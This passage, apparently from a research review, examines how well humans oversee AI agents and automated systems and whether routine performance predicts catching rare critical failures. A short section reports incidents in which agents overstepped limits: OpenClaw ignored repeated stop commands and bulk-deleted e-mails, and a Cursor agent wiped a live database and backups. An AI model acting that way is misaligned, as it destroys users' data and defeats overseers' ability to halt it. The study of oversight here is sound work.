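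Code reviewers also became more likely to approve AI agents' work over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public software projects between January and July 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.5 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6 percent in the later half. About half of the reviewers approved more often in their later reviews, and 28 percent approved less often.

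The rise in approval may reflect habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, although the reviewers' comments did not become less varied, less technical or less likely to ask for a specific change. The agents may also have improved over those seven months, or people may have learned which jobs to give them. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the approved code contained more defects, so their study does not show whether the rise in approval was justified.

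### When the agent does not stop

An overseer can also notice a problem and object in time but still fail to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 42 of the incidents, someone recognised a problem and tried to stop, override or hand over the system, but did not regain control. People were involved at every step in 25 of these, such as when the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. In the other 17, the systems acted largely by themselves, which is closer to the situation an overseer faces.

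In one incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to delete her e-mails in bulk. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she got to her computer and shut the program down. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails. Yan describes what appears to be the same incident and adds that the director had told the agent to confirm before acting. At an Australian telecommunications company, an automated system kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

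In another 60 incidents, the failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to intervene before it took effect. A coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts show what people reported, not how often such failures happen. Incident collections contain few cases in which someone typed "stop" and the agent stopped. Even so, the incidents reveal a gap in the experiments, none of which tested whether an agent would obey. Anthropic's testers could reject a command with one click. The director at Meta noticed the problem, understood it and made the right decision, but still lost the e-mails because the only control that worked was in another room.

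## Does routine performance predict performance in the rare critical case?

Critical cases are so rare that an employer may never see a particular overseer handle one. To choose overseers, the employer has to rely on something that happens more often. "Routine performance" can mean at least three such things, which for a developer who supervises a coding agent would be:

- Routine results: how good the finished software is while the agent performs acceptably.
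- Handling of minor problems: how well the developer deals with the small faults that turn up every day, such as a misread instruction.
- A common-problem score: how many serious faults the developer catches in a test that contains far more of them than real work does.

In visual search, people's scores on common problems predict well how often they detect rarer ones, as long as little else changes. The evidence for the other two is much weaker.

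### What routine results measure

When an AI system is working well, the results mostly reflect the system rather than the overseer's skill. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its tasks, and one overseer catches 80 percent of these mistakes while another catches 40 percent. Over 500 tasks, the better overseer misses about one mistake and the weaker one misses about three. With so few mistakes, there is more than a one in five chance that the weaker overseer's record looks at least as good. That estimate assumes someone eventually discovers every missed mistake; if no one discovers any, both overseers appear to have missed none.

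### Trends across systems and rankings of people

The meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect found that more automation tends to improve routine results and worsen takeovers. It compared systems with each other, not people, so it doesn't show that the overseers with the best routine results will be the worst at takeovers. These invented scores for two overseers show why the difference between comparing systems and comparing people matters.

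| | Routine cases handled correctly | Silent failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, little automation | 90% | 80% |
| Tom, little automation | 80% | 60% |
| Maria, much automation | 98% | 60% |
| Tom, much automation | 95% | 40% |

More automation improves both people's routine results but lowers their detection of silent failures by 20 percentage points. Maria does better than Tom on both measures with either system, so a firm that picked the person with the better routine results would pick the right one. An analyst who pooled all four rows and ignored the system would find a correlation of −0.26 between the two measures, and might advise the firm to hire Tom.

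The ranking could also change. Suppose that under heavy automation Maria caught 45 percent of silent failures and Tom caught 55 percent. The average would still fall from 70 to 50 percent, but Tom would now be the better choice. This could happen if Maria's advantage came from regularly doing the task by hand, and the new system ended that practice.

Group averages can't distinguish these two outcomes. That requires scoring the same people on both routine and critical cases, which few studies have done.

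### When only the frequency changes

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, in which Chad Peltier and Mark Becker (2017) analysed the scores of 141 students. Each display contained 24 shapes, and students had to say whether one was a T or all were lopsided Ls. A T appeared in half of the displays in one block of trials and in one in ten in the other. Both blocks contained 27 Ts, and the task was otherwise the same.

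Students' accuracy with common targets correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy with rare ones. Accuracy was the share of targets found minus the share of false alarms. If both scores follow bell curves, a student in the top half with common targets had about a 73 percent chance of being in the top half with rare ones. The average share of targets found fell from 58 percent with common targets to 40 percent with rare ones, but much of the ranking stayed the same, as in the table of Maria's and Tom's scores.

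The paper's figures imply that scores with rare targets had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. By a rough calculation, an employer who hired the best fifth of students on the common-target test could expect them to find about 60 percent of rare targets, compared with 40 percent for the whole group. That is a big improvement for a test of about ten minutes, but the chosen students would still miss about two rare targets in five, about the same share as the average student missed when targets were common.

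The students who did well with common targets also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so they seem to have been better at telling a T from an L, not just quicker to report something.

Peltier and Becker added four more predictors: visual memory, sustained attention, the speed of shifting attention, and introversion. Together with the common-target score, these explained 52 percent of the variation in accuracy with rare targets. The common-target score alone explains about 45 percent (0.67 squared), so the other four add fairly little.

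The correlation is likely to be lower at work, for several reasons. The students did both blocks in one session, so anyone who was tired or bored in one was probably tired or bored in the other. Targets also appeared in one of every ten displays, far more often than most overseers see a critical case. Peltier and Becker suggest that their predictors might work even better at lower prevalence, but they tested only two levels, and the trend could easily stop or reverse. Finally, every student knew what a T looks like and knew that some would appear.

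### How people check cases that turn out to be fine

In the same data, when targets were rare, students who searched longer before deciding that a display contained no T tended to find more targets. The correlation between this search time and accuracy was even higher, at 0.79, but the paper hardly discusses it.

A display with no target is a routine case, so an employer could measure this kind of behaviour without waiting for a critical case or planting one. None of the three meanings of routine performance includes this behaviour, because they all measure outcomes rather than how people reach them.

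In letter search, though, people who look longer mostly look at more of the letters, whereas a code reviewer can look at a file for an hour without testing anything. Overseers who learn that their employer is timing them can also wait a minute before clicking "approve".

A driving study also suggests that behaviour reveals differences between people that routine results do not show. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the test-track experiments in which many people crashed into an object they were looking at. Routine results could not have separated these drivers, because the car had driven itself reliably for 30 minutes for each of them. But three patterns in how drivers behaved before the obstacle appeared were associated with crashing, and the researchers used such patterns to develop an algorithm for predicting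 who would crash.

An algorithm developed on 54 people may work partly because it fits quirks of that group, so it needs to be tested on new drivers. If it also works for them, Uber could probably have predicted how the operator in Tempe would respond to an emergency better from its unreviewed footage of her than from her clean record.

### When the material changes too

Letters on a screen are very different from real work, so *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance and sources of errors* (Peltier and Becker, 2020) added more realistic pictures of baggage items. It accounted for 53 percent of the variation in accuracy with rare targets, almost the same as before.

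*An Individual Differences Approach to Improving Low Target Prevalence Visual Search Performance* (Peltier, 2017) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 134 students searched for two guns, a crossbow and a bomb among harmless items, both when these targets were common and when they were rare. They also took the letter test with common targets. This allows a comparison between a test that closely matches the rare-target task and one that resembles it only loosely.

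The matching test, which used common baggage targets, predicted accuracy with rare baggage targets much better than the letter test did. In a model that included both tests and three other measures, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on the common baggage test was predicted to score 0.72 standard deviations higher with rare baggage targets, compared with 0.13 for the letter test. An employer who already knows how well someone finds common guns would therefore learn little more from their letter test score about how well they find rare ones. Sustained attention and attention shifting, which had helped to predict accuracy in the letter experiment, no longer predicted it significantly.

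Peltier found that a formula fitted to the letter experiment explained 42 percent of the variation among the new students with no adjustment, which shows that the formula is fairly stable. It does not show that an employer can choose baggage screeners with a letter test, because the scores that went into the formula included the new students' accuracy with common baggage targets.

Another experiment, in which 64 people did three different visual search tasks, found even less carry-over between tasks. People were consistent when they repeated the same task, so the scores were not just noise. But how well someone did on one task did not predict how well they did on the other two. There may be no general skill at visual search, and it would be optimistic to assume there is one for overseeing AI systems.

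### Emergencies that people know are coming

In training, airline pilots regularly rehearse a standard set of emergencies that they meet far less often in flight. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave each of 18 airline pilots three of these emergencies, both in the familiar training version and unexpectedly. The pilots responded similarly well to the familiar versions. They responded less well when the emergencies came unexpectedly, and some did much worse than others.

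The problem and the correct response were the same in both versions, but in the unexpected version pilots had to recognise the emergency and choose what to do before they could act. In a rehearsal, pilots know roughly what is about to happen and only have to carry out the response.

This group trend doesn't show whether the best pilots in rehearsal were still the best when surprised. With only 18 pilots, any estimate of the correlation between rehearsed and surprised performance would be very uncertain. Rehearsal scores also can't be used to choose people if nearly everyone does well, because the pilots who will struggle when surprised score about the same as the rest. Peltier and Becker's letter search did not have this problem because it was hard enough that people's scores varied.

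The same could happen with overseers of AI agents. If they were warned during a test that the next request might contain an obviously destructive command, nearly all of them would reject it. But in Anthropic's experiment, where testers had no such warning, 86 percent failed to reject one.

### What people can do and what they usually do

Tests can also mislead because they measure people at their best, while routine oversight depends on how people usually work. Occupational psychologists call these maximum and typical performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces the idea to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who wrote that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does".

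Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) applied the distinction between typical and maximum performance to jobs. In their account, people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. Almost everyone tries hard under these conditions, so the remaining differences in performance mainly reflect ability. Typical performance also depends on how much effort people choose to make when nobody seems to be watching.

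Klehe and Anderson tested this account in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007). They had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up computer parts on two retailers' websites and comparing the prices. They blocked the sites' search functions to make the task tedious, and eight other students walked out. Students tried harder under maximum-performance conditions than under typical ones, and their performance depended more on knowledge and skill and less on motivation.

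Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Business students rated each other's teamwork over their first term and over a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability and motivation both predicted teamwork over the term, but only ability predicted it over the five days.

A later meta-analysis estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at 0.42. With that correlation, someone in the top half for typical performance has about a 64 percent chance of being in the top half for maximum performance. The relationship varied with task complexity, how researchers measured performance, and the setting.

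The true correlation may be higher than 0.42. Klehe and Latham point out that many field studies measured the two kinds of performance on different skills, in different situations or at different times, and any of these differences would lower the correlation. They quote Sackett, who concluded in 2007, after reading everything published until then, that little research had directly examined the strength of the relationship. He wanted studies that measured both kinds of performance reliably, in the same way and at the same time. Comparisons between an overseer's daily work and a critical case rarely come close to meeting those criteria.

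After a takeover request, the overseer knows that the next few seconds matter and will almost certainly try hard. In a silent failure, the overseer gets no such warning and has to notice the problem while making only an ordinary effort. A formal test, where people also try hard, should therefore predict the response to an announced failure better than it predicts whether someone notices a silent one. This is an inference from studies of price comparison and teamwork, and it needs testing on overseers.

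The distinction fits what happened in Tempe, where the operator's ability to respond was less of a problem than what she chose to look at when the car seemed to be driving well.

Telling people they are being evaluated doesn't necessarily produce their best performance. Anthropic's testers knew about the evaluation but not its purpose, and their sessions could be long, so their work did not meet Sackett and colleagues' definition of maximum performance.

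### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In one survey, developers who said they reviewed their agents' code carefully were only slightly less likely than other developers to say they often approved actions their agents asked to take without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent (64 of 105) also said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67 percent (65 of 97) of the other developers.

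That gap could easily be due to chance. Within the confidence interval, the careful reviewers' odds of approving actions this way could be less than half the other reviewers' odds, or about 40 percent higher. The survey therefore can't rule out a useful relationship, but it shows no sign of a strong one.

Differences between reviewing code and approving actions could explain this. A reviewer can reread finished code, while a developer handling an approval request has to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of other work. The action may also cause harm that never shows up in the code. For example, a command can delete data without changing the program.

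About 65 percent of the developers surveyed said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. An overseer's record of interventions may therefore consist mostly of small course corrections, and skill at making them may be only weakly related to skill at spotting a dangerous command.

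Whether developers inspected diffs, which show which lines of code have changed, was more informative than their general claim to be careful. Those who did were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to files containing secrets. Perhaps people who want to see what changed in the code also want to see what a command will do. But Wu and colleagues tested 76 combinations of habit and action and found only six significant relationships. In one of those, developers who consulted documentation were more likely, not less, to let agents read secret files without close review.

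Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who were not. The relationship persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Asking job candidates about famous failures therefore probably won't show how carefully they will read a permission request.

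All these answers are self-reports, which is a serious weakness. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and the headline figure does not distinguish developers who approve web access this way from those who approve deletions this way. The survey included no critical case, so it cannot show that careful code reviewers would miss one. It only makes it less plausible that they are careful about everything an agent does.

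### Which similarities make prediction work

How well a test predicts who will catch rare targets seems to depend less on how often targets appear in it than on how closely its problems match the real ones. When Peltier and Becker made targets five times rarer, the people who had done well still tended to do well. The baggage test, however, predicted detection of rare weapons far better than the letter test did. A useful test for a developer who approves an agent's commands would therefore include dangerous commands in the same kind of permission request the developer normally sees, rather than ask about faulty code.

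The test also has to require the same steps as the real case. The pilots' rehearsals tested how they carried out a response, but hardly whether they could recognise the emergency. A test of silent failures has to require the overseer to notice the failure without prompting. It should also take place during ordinary work, because a short examination shows how hard people can concentrate rather than how hard they usually do.

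Even a well-matched test would predict which overseers will do best more accurately than it would predict how many critical cases they will catch. The students detected 58 percent of targets when targets were common but 40 percent when they were rare, and real critical cases are much rarer than one in ten.

A test that makes a problem common soon stops it from being a surprise. This matters less for baggage screeners, who always know that they are looking for weapons. Such tests are likely to predict performance worst for failures that the overseer has never thought to look for.

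## Which abilities and momentary states predict a good takeover?

The tests that best predicted who would find rare targets closely resembled the task itself. Many employers have no such test, but general tests of memory, attention or personality are easier to obtain. An overseer's state just before a failure may matter too, since a person's alertness changes during the day. Some evidence suggests that general tests and measures of momentary state both help predict how well someone will take over, but neither is reliable enough to depend on.

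### Working memory and resisting distraction

*Highly automated driving*, a simulator experiment published in December 2025, analysed the lasting abilities of 113 drivers aged 20 to 60. Each driver took nine tests of attention, memory, coordination and self-control, and faced one dangerous takeover.

Participants read a scrolling text for about six minutes while their car followed another at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, and the system requested a takeover. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds later. Drivers could brake to a stop, wait for both cars to pass, or merge between them. Fifty drivers collided with another vehicle, mostly the first of the faster cars, and 63 did not.

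Drivers who avoided a collision scored higher on the Corsi task, which tests spatial working memory (the ability to hold locations in mind for a few seconds) by having people watch squares light up on a grid and repeat the sequence. They were also slower to cancel a key press when an arrow turned red, a test of inhibitory control. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. For memory, this means that a randomly chosen driver who avoided a collision would outscore a randomly chosen driver who did not about 62 percent of the time. The other ten test scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither of the two differences would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

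The researchers then compared all 32,767 possible combinations of 15 measures (the 12 test scores, age and two measures of driving experience) and selected a combination of five.

| One standard deviation higher on | Change in the odds of avoiding a collision |
|---|---|
| Spatial working memory | +56% |
| Hand-eye coordination | +42% |
| Distance driven per year | +24% |
| Ignoring distracting arrows | −30% |
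| Cancelling a response | −34% |

The average driver had a 56 percent chance of avoiding a collision. By these figures, remembering two more squares would raise that to about 66 percent.

The model classified 71 percent of the drivers correctly, compared with 56 percent for predicting that nobody would crash. It wrongly predicted success for 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed. Its accuracy would probably be lower for new drivers. The researchers tested each driver with a model fitted to the other 112, but they used the same drivers to choose the best-performing of 32,767 combinations of measures. With all 15 measures, the model was right only 60 percent of the time, so most of its advantage over predicting no crashes came from that selection. The researchers shuffled the five chosen measures 10,000 times and never matched the original accuracy, but they did not repeat the selection on the shuffled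 data.

Surprisingly, drivers with better inhibitory control had more collisions. The researchers suggest that people who are good at shutting out distractions concentrated harder on the text and were slower to switch back to the road, but this is a guess because they did not track drivers' eyes. An earlier experiment that they cite found no link between inhibition and takeovers, although its second task was auditory and left drivers free to watch the road. Working memory did help in that experiment when drivers had no second task, which makes it the better supported of the two predictors.

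Working memory probably matters most when time is short. These drivers had about five seconds to see where the other cars were, whereas someone reviewing an agent's code can reread it and take notes. The researchers also excluded participants who ignored the takeover request or lost control of the car, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who fail to respond.

### Predicting who stays vigilant

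Most overseers have to keep watching for a long time before anything happens. According to *Predicting Battlefield Vigilance*, standard psychological tests typically predict less than 10 percent of the variation in how well people do this (a correlation of about 0.3 at most).

That study gave 462 people a more varied set of measures, including mental ability tests, a short but demanding vigilance task, and ratings of their own stress. Participants also monitored a simulated battlefield display for an hour. The measures predicted 24 to 44 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the version of the display task. This is a big improvement, but some of the measures reflected more than lasting ability. The short vigilance task was a miniature version of the job, and the stress ratings probably depended partly on how people felt that day.

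Personality seems less useful. In *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences*, people who scored higher on extroversion, openness or verbal intelligence were better at monitoring for a cue. The paper also describes a meta-analysis of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the moment comes. Even the most relevant personality traits correlated with it at only 0.09 to 0.10. At 0.10, someone in the top half on the trait has a 53 percent chance of being in the top half on the task. In Peltier and Becker's letter search, introversion rather than extroversion helped predict accuracy. The two findings could both be right, since the tasks differ, but an employer could not safely hire for either trait.

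### Habits from manual driving

The way people already do a job may predict more than abstract tests do. In *Once a driver, always a driver* (2024), de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had 38 Porsche employees drive a simulator by hand and, usually on a later day, take over from an automated car six times. Each time, the car warned them 5, 7 or 20 seconds before it reached roadworks.

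Drivers who normally kept a longer distance from the car ahead also took over more cautiously. Following distance on a rural road correlated at 0.43 with the minimum time to collision and at −0.45 with the lowest speed during the takeover, so these drivers left more time and braked more. The time people took to change lanes in manual driving correlated at 0.66 with the time they took after a takeover request, and at 0.48 after adjusting for driving experience. The high correlation of 0.66 is understandable because both times measure nearly the same manoeuvre.

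These are correlations within one group, and de Winter and colleagues did not test predictions on new drivers. The measures also predicted driving style rather than quality. A driver who brakes a lot may be sensibly cautious or may get hit from behind. The closest measure here to takeover time, how soon drivers first moved the steering wheel, was not strongly related to the other measures. De Winter and colleagues point out that a single reaction time is unreliable and that researchers need to average several per person.

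### Workload, fatigue and trust in air traffic control

Drivers in both these experiments received a warning. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested whether people's momentary states could predict, minutes in advance, how they would respond to a silent failure.

In the study, 204 students learned to manage simulated air traffic. They accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off as they left, and prevented conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. They then worked through three 30-minute scenarios with automated help. For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to work out which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft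 1,000 feet higher. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and failed on the same six.

The task paused every three minutes, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Each failure came about three minutes after one of these pauses. The researchers checked whether a student's state had changed by comparing the average of the last two ratings before each failure with the student's own overall average. They compared students with each other using each student's average over all 30 ratings.

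Students whose automation resolved conflicts itself took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students whose automation highlighted conflicts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these missed conflicts they resolved. The highlighting group raised more false alarms, perhaps because its automation also highlighted pairs that would only pass close to each other.

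Four relationships between states and accuracy were significant across both groups. The last column shows what each would mean for a student who normally resolves 80 percent of missed conflicts.

| One point higher | Odds of resolving a missed conflict | Instead of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, compared with own average | divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue, compared with own average | divided by 1.40 | 74% |
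| Fatigue, compared with other students | divided by 1.13 | 78% |
| Trust, compared with own average | multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |

Engagement did not predict accuracy, and none of the four states predicted response time across both groups. Students did worse when they reported more workload than usual for them, but those who generally reported more workload than others did no worse overall. An employer who only compared overseers with each other would therefore miss this effect.

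High workload and fatigue ratings may not explain the misses. Workload and fatigue tended to rise together, and Griffiths and colleagues analysed them separately, so their effects may overlap. Their model also did not adjust for which of the six conflicts the automation had missed. Heavy traffic could raise everyone's workload and also make a conflict harder to spot. If so, a high rating would still be a useful warning, but reducing the traffic might help more than giving the person a rest.

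The result for trust seems odd, because researchers usually blame missed failures on too much trust. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may mean a person has learned to predict what the automation will do. Alternatively, students who missed failures may have come to trust the automation less, because an alarm sounded whenever two aircraft got too close and they soon found out what they had missed.

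### Findings that did not replicate

The group had already studied this question in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), in which 102 students used the version of the automation that resolves conflicts itself. Another 102 students used that version in the 2025 study, and the results were different.

| When this rose above a student's own average | 2022 | 2025 |
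|---|---|---|
| Trust | Slower responses, if the student's trust was generally average or high | No significant effect |
| Fatigue | Faster responses, if the student's fatigue was generally low | No significant effect |
| Workload | No effect | More missed conflicts |

In the 2022 study, each extra point of trust slowed the most trusting students by 9.79 seconds, and each extra point of fatigue sped up the least tired students by 5.24 seconds.

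The two samples were similar in age and gender and performed about equally well. The 2025 students had first spent an hour judging conflicts by hand and reported more fatigue and a higher workload, which may explain some of the difference in results. But the 2022 effects appeared only in subgroups, where chance findings are common. An overseer's rising trust would be a warning sign based on the 2022 results, but a good sign based on the combined 2025 results.

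In 2025, trust and fatigue had significant effects on accuracy only among students with the highlighting. This does not show that these states matter more with less automation, because allowing the effects to differ between the two versions did not improve the researchers' predictions.

### Predictions from eyes, heart and skin

Few employers could interrupt overseers every three minutes to ask how tired they are, but sensors could track their states without interrupting them. *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Students in a simulator did a memory task on a tablet until the car told them to take over. The researchers had usable data on 828 takeovers by 129 people. They classed 109 of these as bad because the takeover ended in a collision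 or the driver's reaction time, acceleration or control of the car was far worse than average.

The researchers' best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested it only on people whose data they had not used to build it. Using data from the last three seconds before the request, it classified 84.3 percent of takeovers correctly, but always predicting a good takeover would have been correct 86.8 percent of the time.

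The paper also gives the model's precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) as 64.5 percent and its recall (the share of cases it catches) as 63.9 percent. These figures are compatible with the stated accuracy only if they are averages across good and bad takeovers. If so, the model gave about 100 warnings of a bad takeover, of which about 40 were correct, and it missed about 70 other bad takeovers, nearly two-thirds of the total. It still did much better than chance, because the same number of random warnings would have caught about 13.

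Much of the model's success came from information about the driving situation rather than the driver. Given only the amount of traffic, the type of manoeuvre and the length of the warning, the model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 61.1 percent. Adding all the sensors raised the score to 64.0 percent.

*Predicting Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Du, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for predicting how drivers rated their own takeovers. The model correctly classified ratings as above or below the median 70.2 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by guessing. This is weaker evidence about safety, because drivers' ratings may not match how they drove.

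The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, published similar work by Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*. In the experiment, 32 people played Tetris in a simulated automated car between takeovers. Predictions were best with data from the 9 to 14 seconds before a takeover, peaking at 11 seconds. Skin conductance was the most useful measure. The published summary includes no accuracy figures.

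The best window was 3 seconds in one study, 11 seconds in another, and 36 seconds for drivers' own ratings. In the first study, many longer windows did about as well, so none of these numbers deserves much weight.

Han and colleagues also recommend models that adapt to each driver. This makes sense because people's bodies differ, but such a model would need examples of the same person taking over well and badly, and an overseer at work may go years without having to take over.

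*EEG-based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance* reached a similar accuracy with a model based on brain signals. The model sorted takeovers by 72 people into high, medium and low quality, and agreed 84.2 percent of the time with reviewers who had watched the videos. But the researchers extracted 480 measures from the brain signals and had at most 576 examples, eight from each person. A model can easily learn the quirks of such a small data set, so its accuracy on new people matters more than the 84.2 percent.

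Participants in all these driving studies took over several times in a session. In the larger study by Du and colleagues, each request came after about 90 seconds of the memory task, so participants soon knew roughly what to expect. The sensors may have detected how people prepare for a request, which would not help with a silent failure. Some evidence also weighs against relying on heart rate in slower work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, heart rate did not differ reliably between defects people caught and defects they missed.

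### Startle and surprise

How well a person takes over depends partly on reactions that occur only once the failure begins, such as startle and surprise. Startle is a bodily and emotional reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from an event that does not fit what a person expected, so a display that quietly goes blank may surprise a pilot without startling them.

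Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. In a moving simulator, 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a false stall warning and two uneventful flights. While flying, they heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

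Responses to the numbers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle. Surprise had no significant effect on speed, and neither reaction had a significant effect on accuracy. The effect of startle is small. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest would add about 0.2 seconds, whereas the engine failure added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, after adjustment for startle and surprise.

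Surprise may still harm performance. Chen and colleagues compared pilots' reactions within the same scenario, which removes any effect a scenario had on everybody. Across the eight scenarios, the more surprising ones tended to slow pilots more (a correlation of 0.72), but they also differed in other ways, such as how much manual flying they required. The pilots also knew the experiment was about startle and surprise. The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' study, by contrast, did worse when a familiar emergency came unexpectedly.

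The experiment measured how quickly pilots processed numbers, not how well they saved the aircraft. A pilot who ignores the numbers to deal with a failed engine is doing the right thing, and the researchers had told pilots to put flying first. Startle is also of limited use for prediction because no one can measure it until the takeover has begun. Pilots with more flight hours slowed down less (a correlation of about −0.60), and an employer could check those hours in advance.

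### Lasting traits and momentary states

The studies that come closest to predicting takeovers differ in how hard a test they faced.

| Study | What the researchers predicted | Tested on new people? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Highly automated driving* | Whether a driver would crash | Partly, because they chose the measures using the same drivers | Announced, once per person |
| de Winter and colleagues | How cautiously a driver would take over | No | Announced, six times |
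| Du and colleagues | Whether a takeover would be good or bad | Yes | Announced, four or eight times |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Whether a student would catch a missed conflict | Yes for the 2022 findings, which failed; no for the new ones | Silent, six times in 90 minutes |

None of these studies tested a failure that was both silent and truly unexpected. Even the drivers who faced a single dangerous takeover had practised taking over a few minutes earlier.

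In the air traffic results, differences within the same student accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in whether students caught a failure and 85 percent of the variation in how fast they responded. These shares include luck and differences between the six conflicts as well as momentary states. The ratings explained only part of the within-student variation in catching failures, and almost none of it in response time.

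Momentary states are also hard to separate from lasting traits. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) followed 37 drivers for a week with wristbands and daily questionnaires. Lasting differences between people accounted for 82 percent of the variation in heart rate variability during sleep, 39 percent of that in stress and 15 percent of that in sleep quality. A single reading of heart rate variability therefore reflects these lasting differences more than the driver's state that day. To detect a bad day, an employer would have to compare each reading with the same person's earlier ones. Hakiminejad and colleagues plan to link such records to takeovers in a simulator but have not yet done so.

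For people who oversee AI agents, a rise in workload above the person's usual level is probably the most promising of these warning signs. The evidence comes from silent failures, and it fits Liang and colleagues' finding that drivers with more spare capacity took over better. Workload is also easy to track, because a company can count the requests an overseer has to handle each hour without using sensors. However, most of the evidence comes from one study of students, and the same research group had found no effect of workload three years earlier.

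## How many critical cases does it take to know how good an overseer is?

Researchers need a record of how people did in critical cases to find out who handles them well, and most records cover only a few cases per person. Each driver in *Highly automated driving* faced one dangerous takeover, and each student in the air traffic experiment had six missed conflicts to catch.

### What a short record leaves open

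Suppose an overseer has caught 7 of 10 critical cases. The best guess is that they catch 70 percent in the long run, but the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates compatible with the record, runs from 40 to 89 percent. The interval comes from the Wilson formula, which works fairly well for small samples:

[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

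Here *p* is the share of cases caught, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

| Record | 95% interval for the long-run catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 34% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 21 of 30 | 52% to 83% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

An overseer who has caught 30 problems in a row could still have a miss rate of nearly 10 percent. Someone who misses 9.5 percent of problems has a 5 percent chance of catching 30 in a row. As a rule of thumb, *n* catches without a miss rule out miss rates above about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 percent therefore takes about 300 catches in a row.

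If one case in a thousand is critical, an overseer has to handle about 30,000 cases to see 30 critical ones. At 200 cases a day, that takes 150 working days, and seeing 300 critical cases would take about six years. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* suggests that several thousand cases would give reliable data on one person at the prevalence of cancer screening, about 0.3 percent. That seems optimistic, because 5,000 scans would contain only about 15 cancers, and if a radiologist found 11 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate would be 48 to 89 percent.

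Comparing two overseers takes even more events. If one catches 80 percent of problems and the other catches 60 percent, each needs to face about 80 problems before an employer has a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. All these calculations assume that the events are equally hard, which they rarely are in real work.

### Measurement reliability

Employers and researchers often care less about a person's exact catch rate than about who is better. Measurement reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance or circumstance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, set out the standard model, in which each person's score is a true score plus a random error:

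reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

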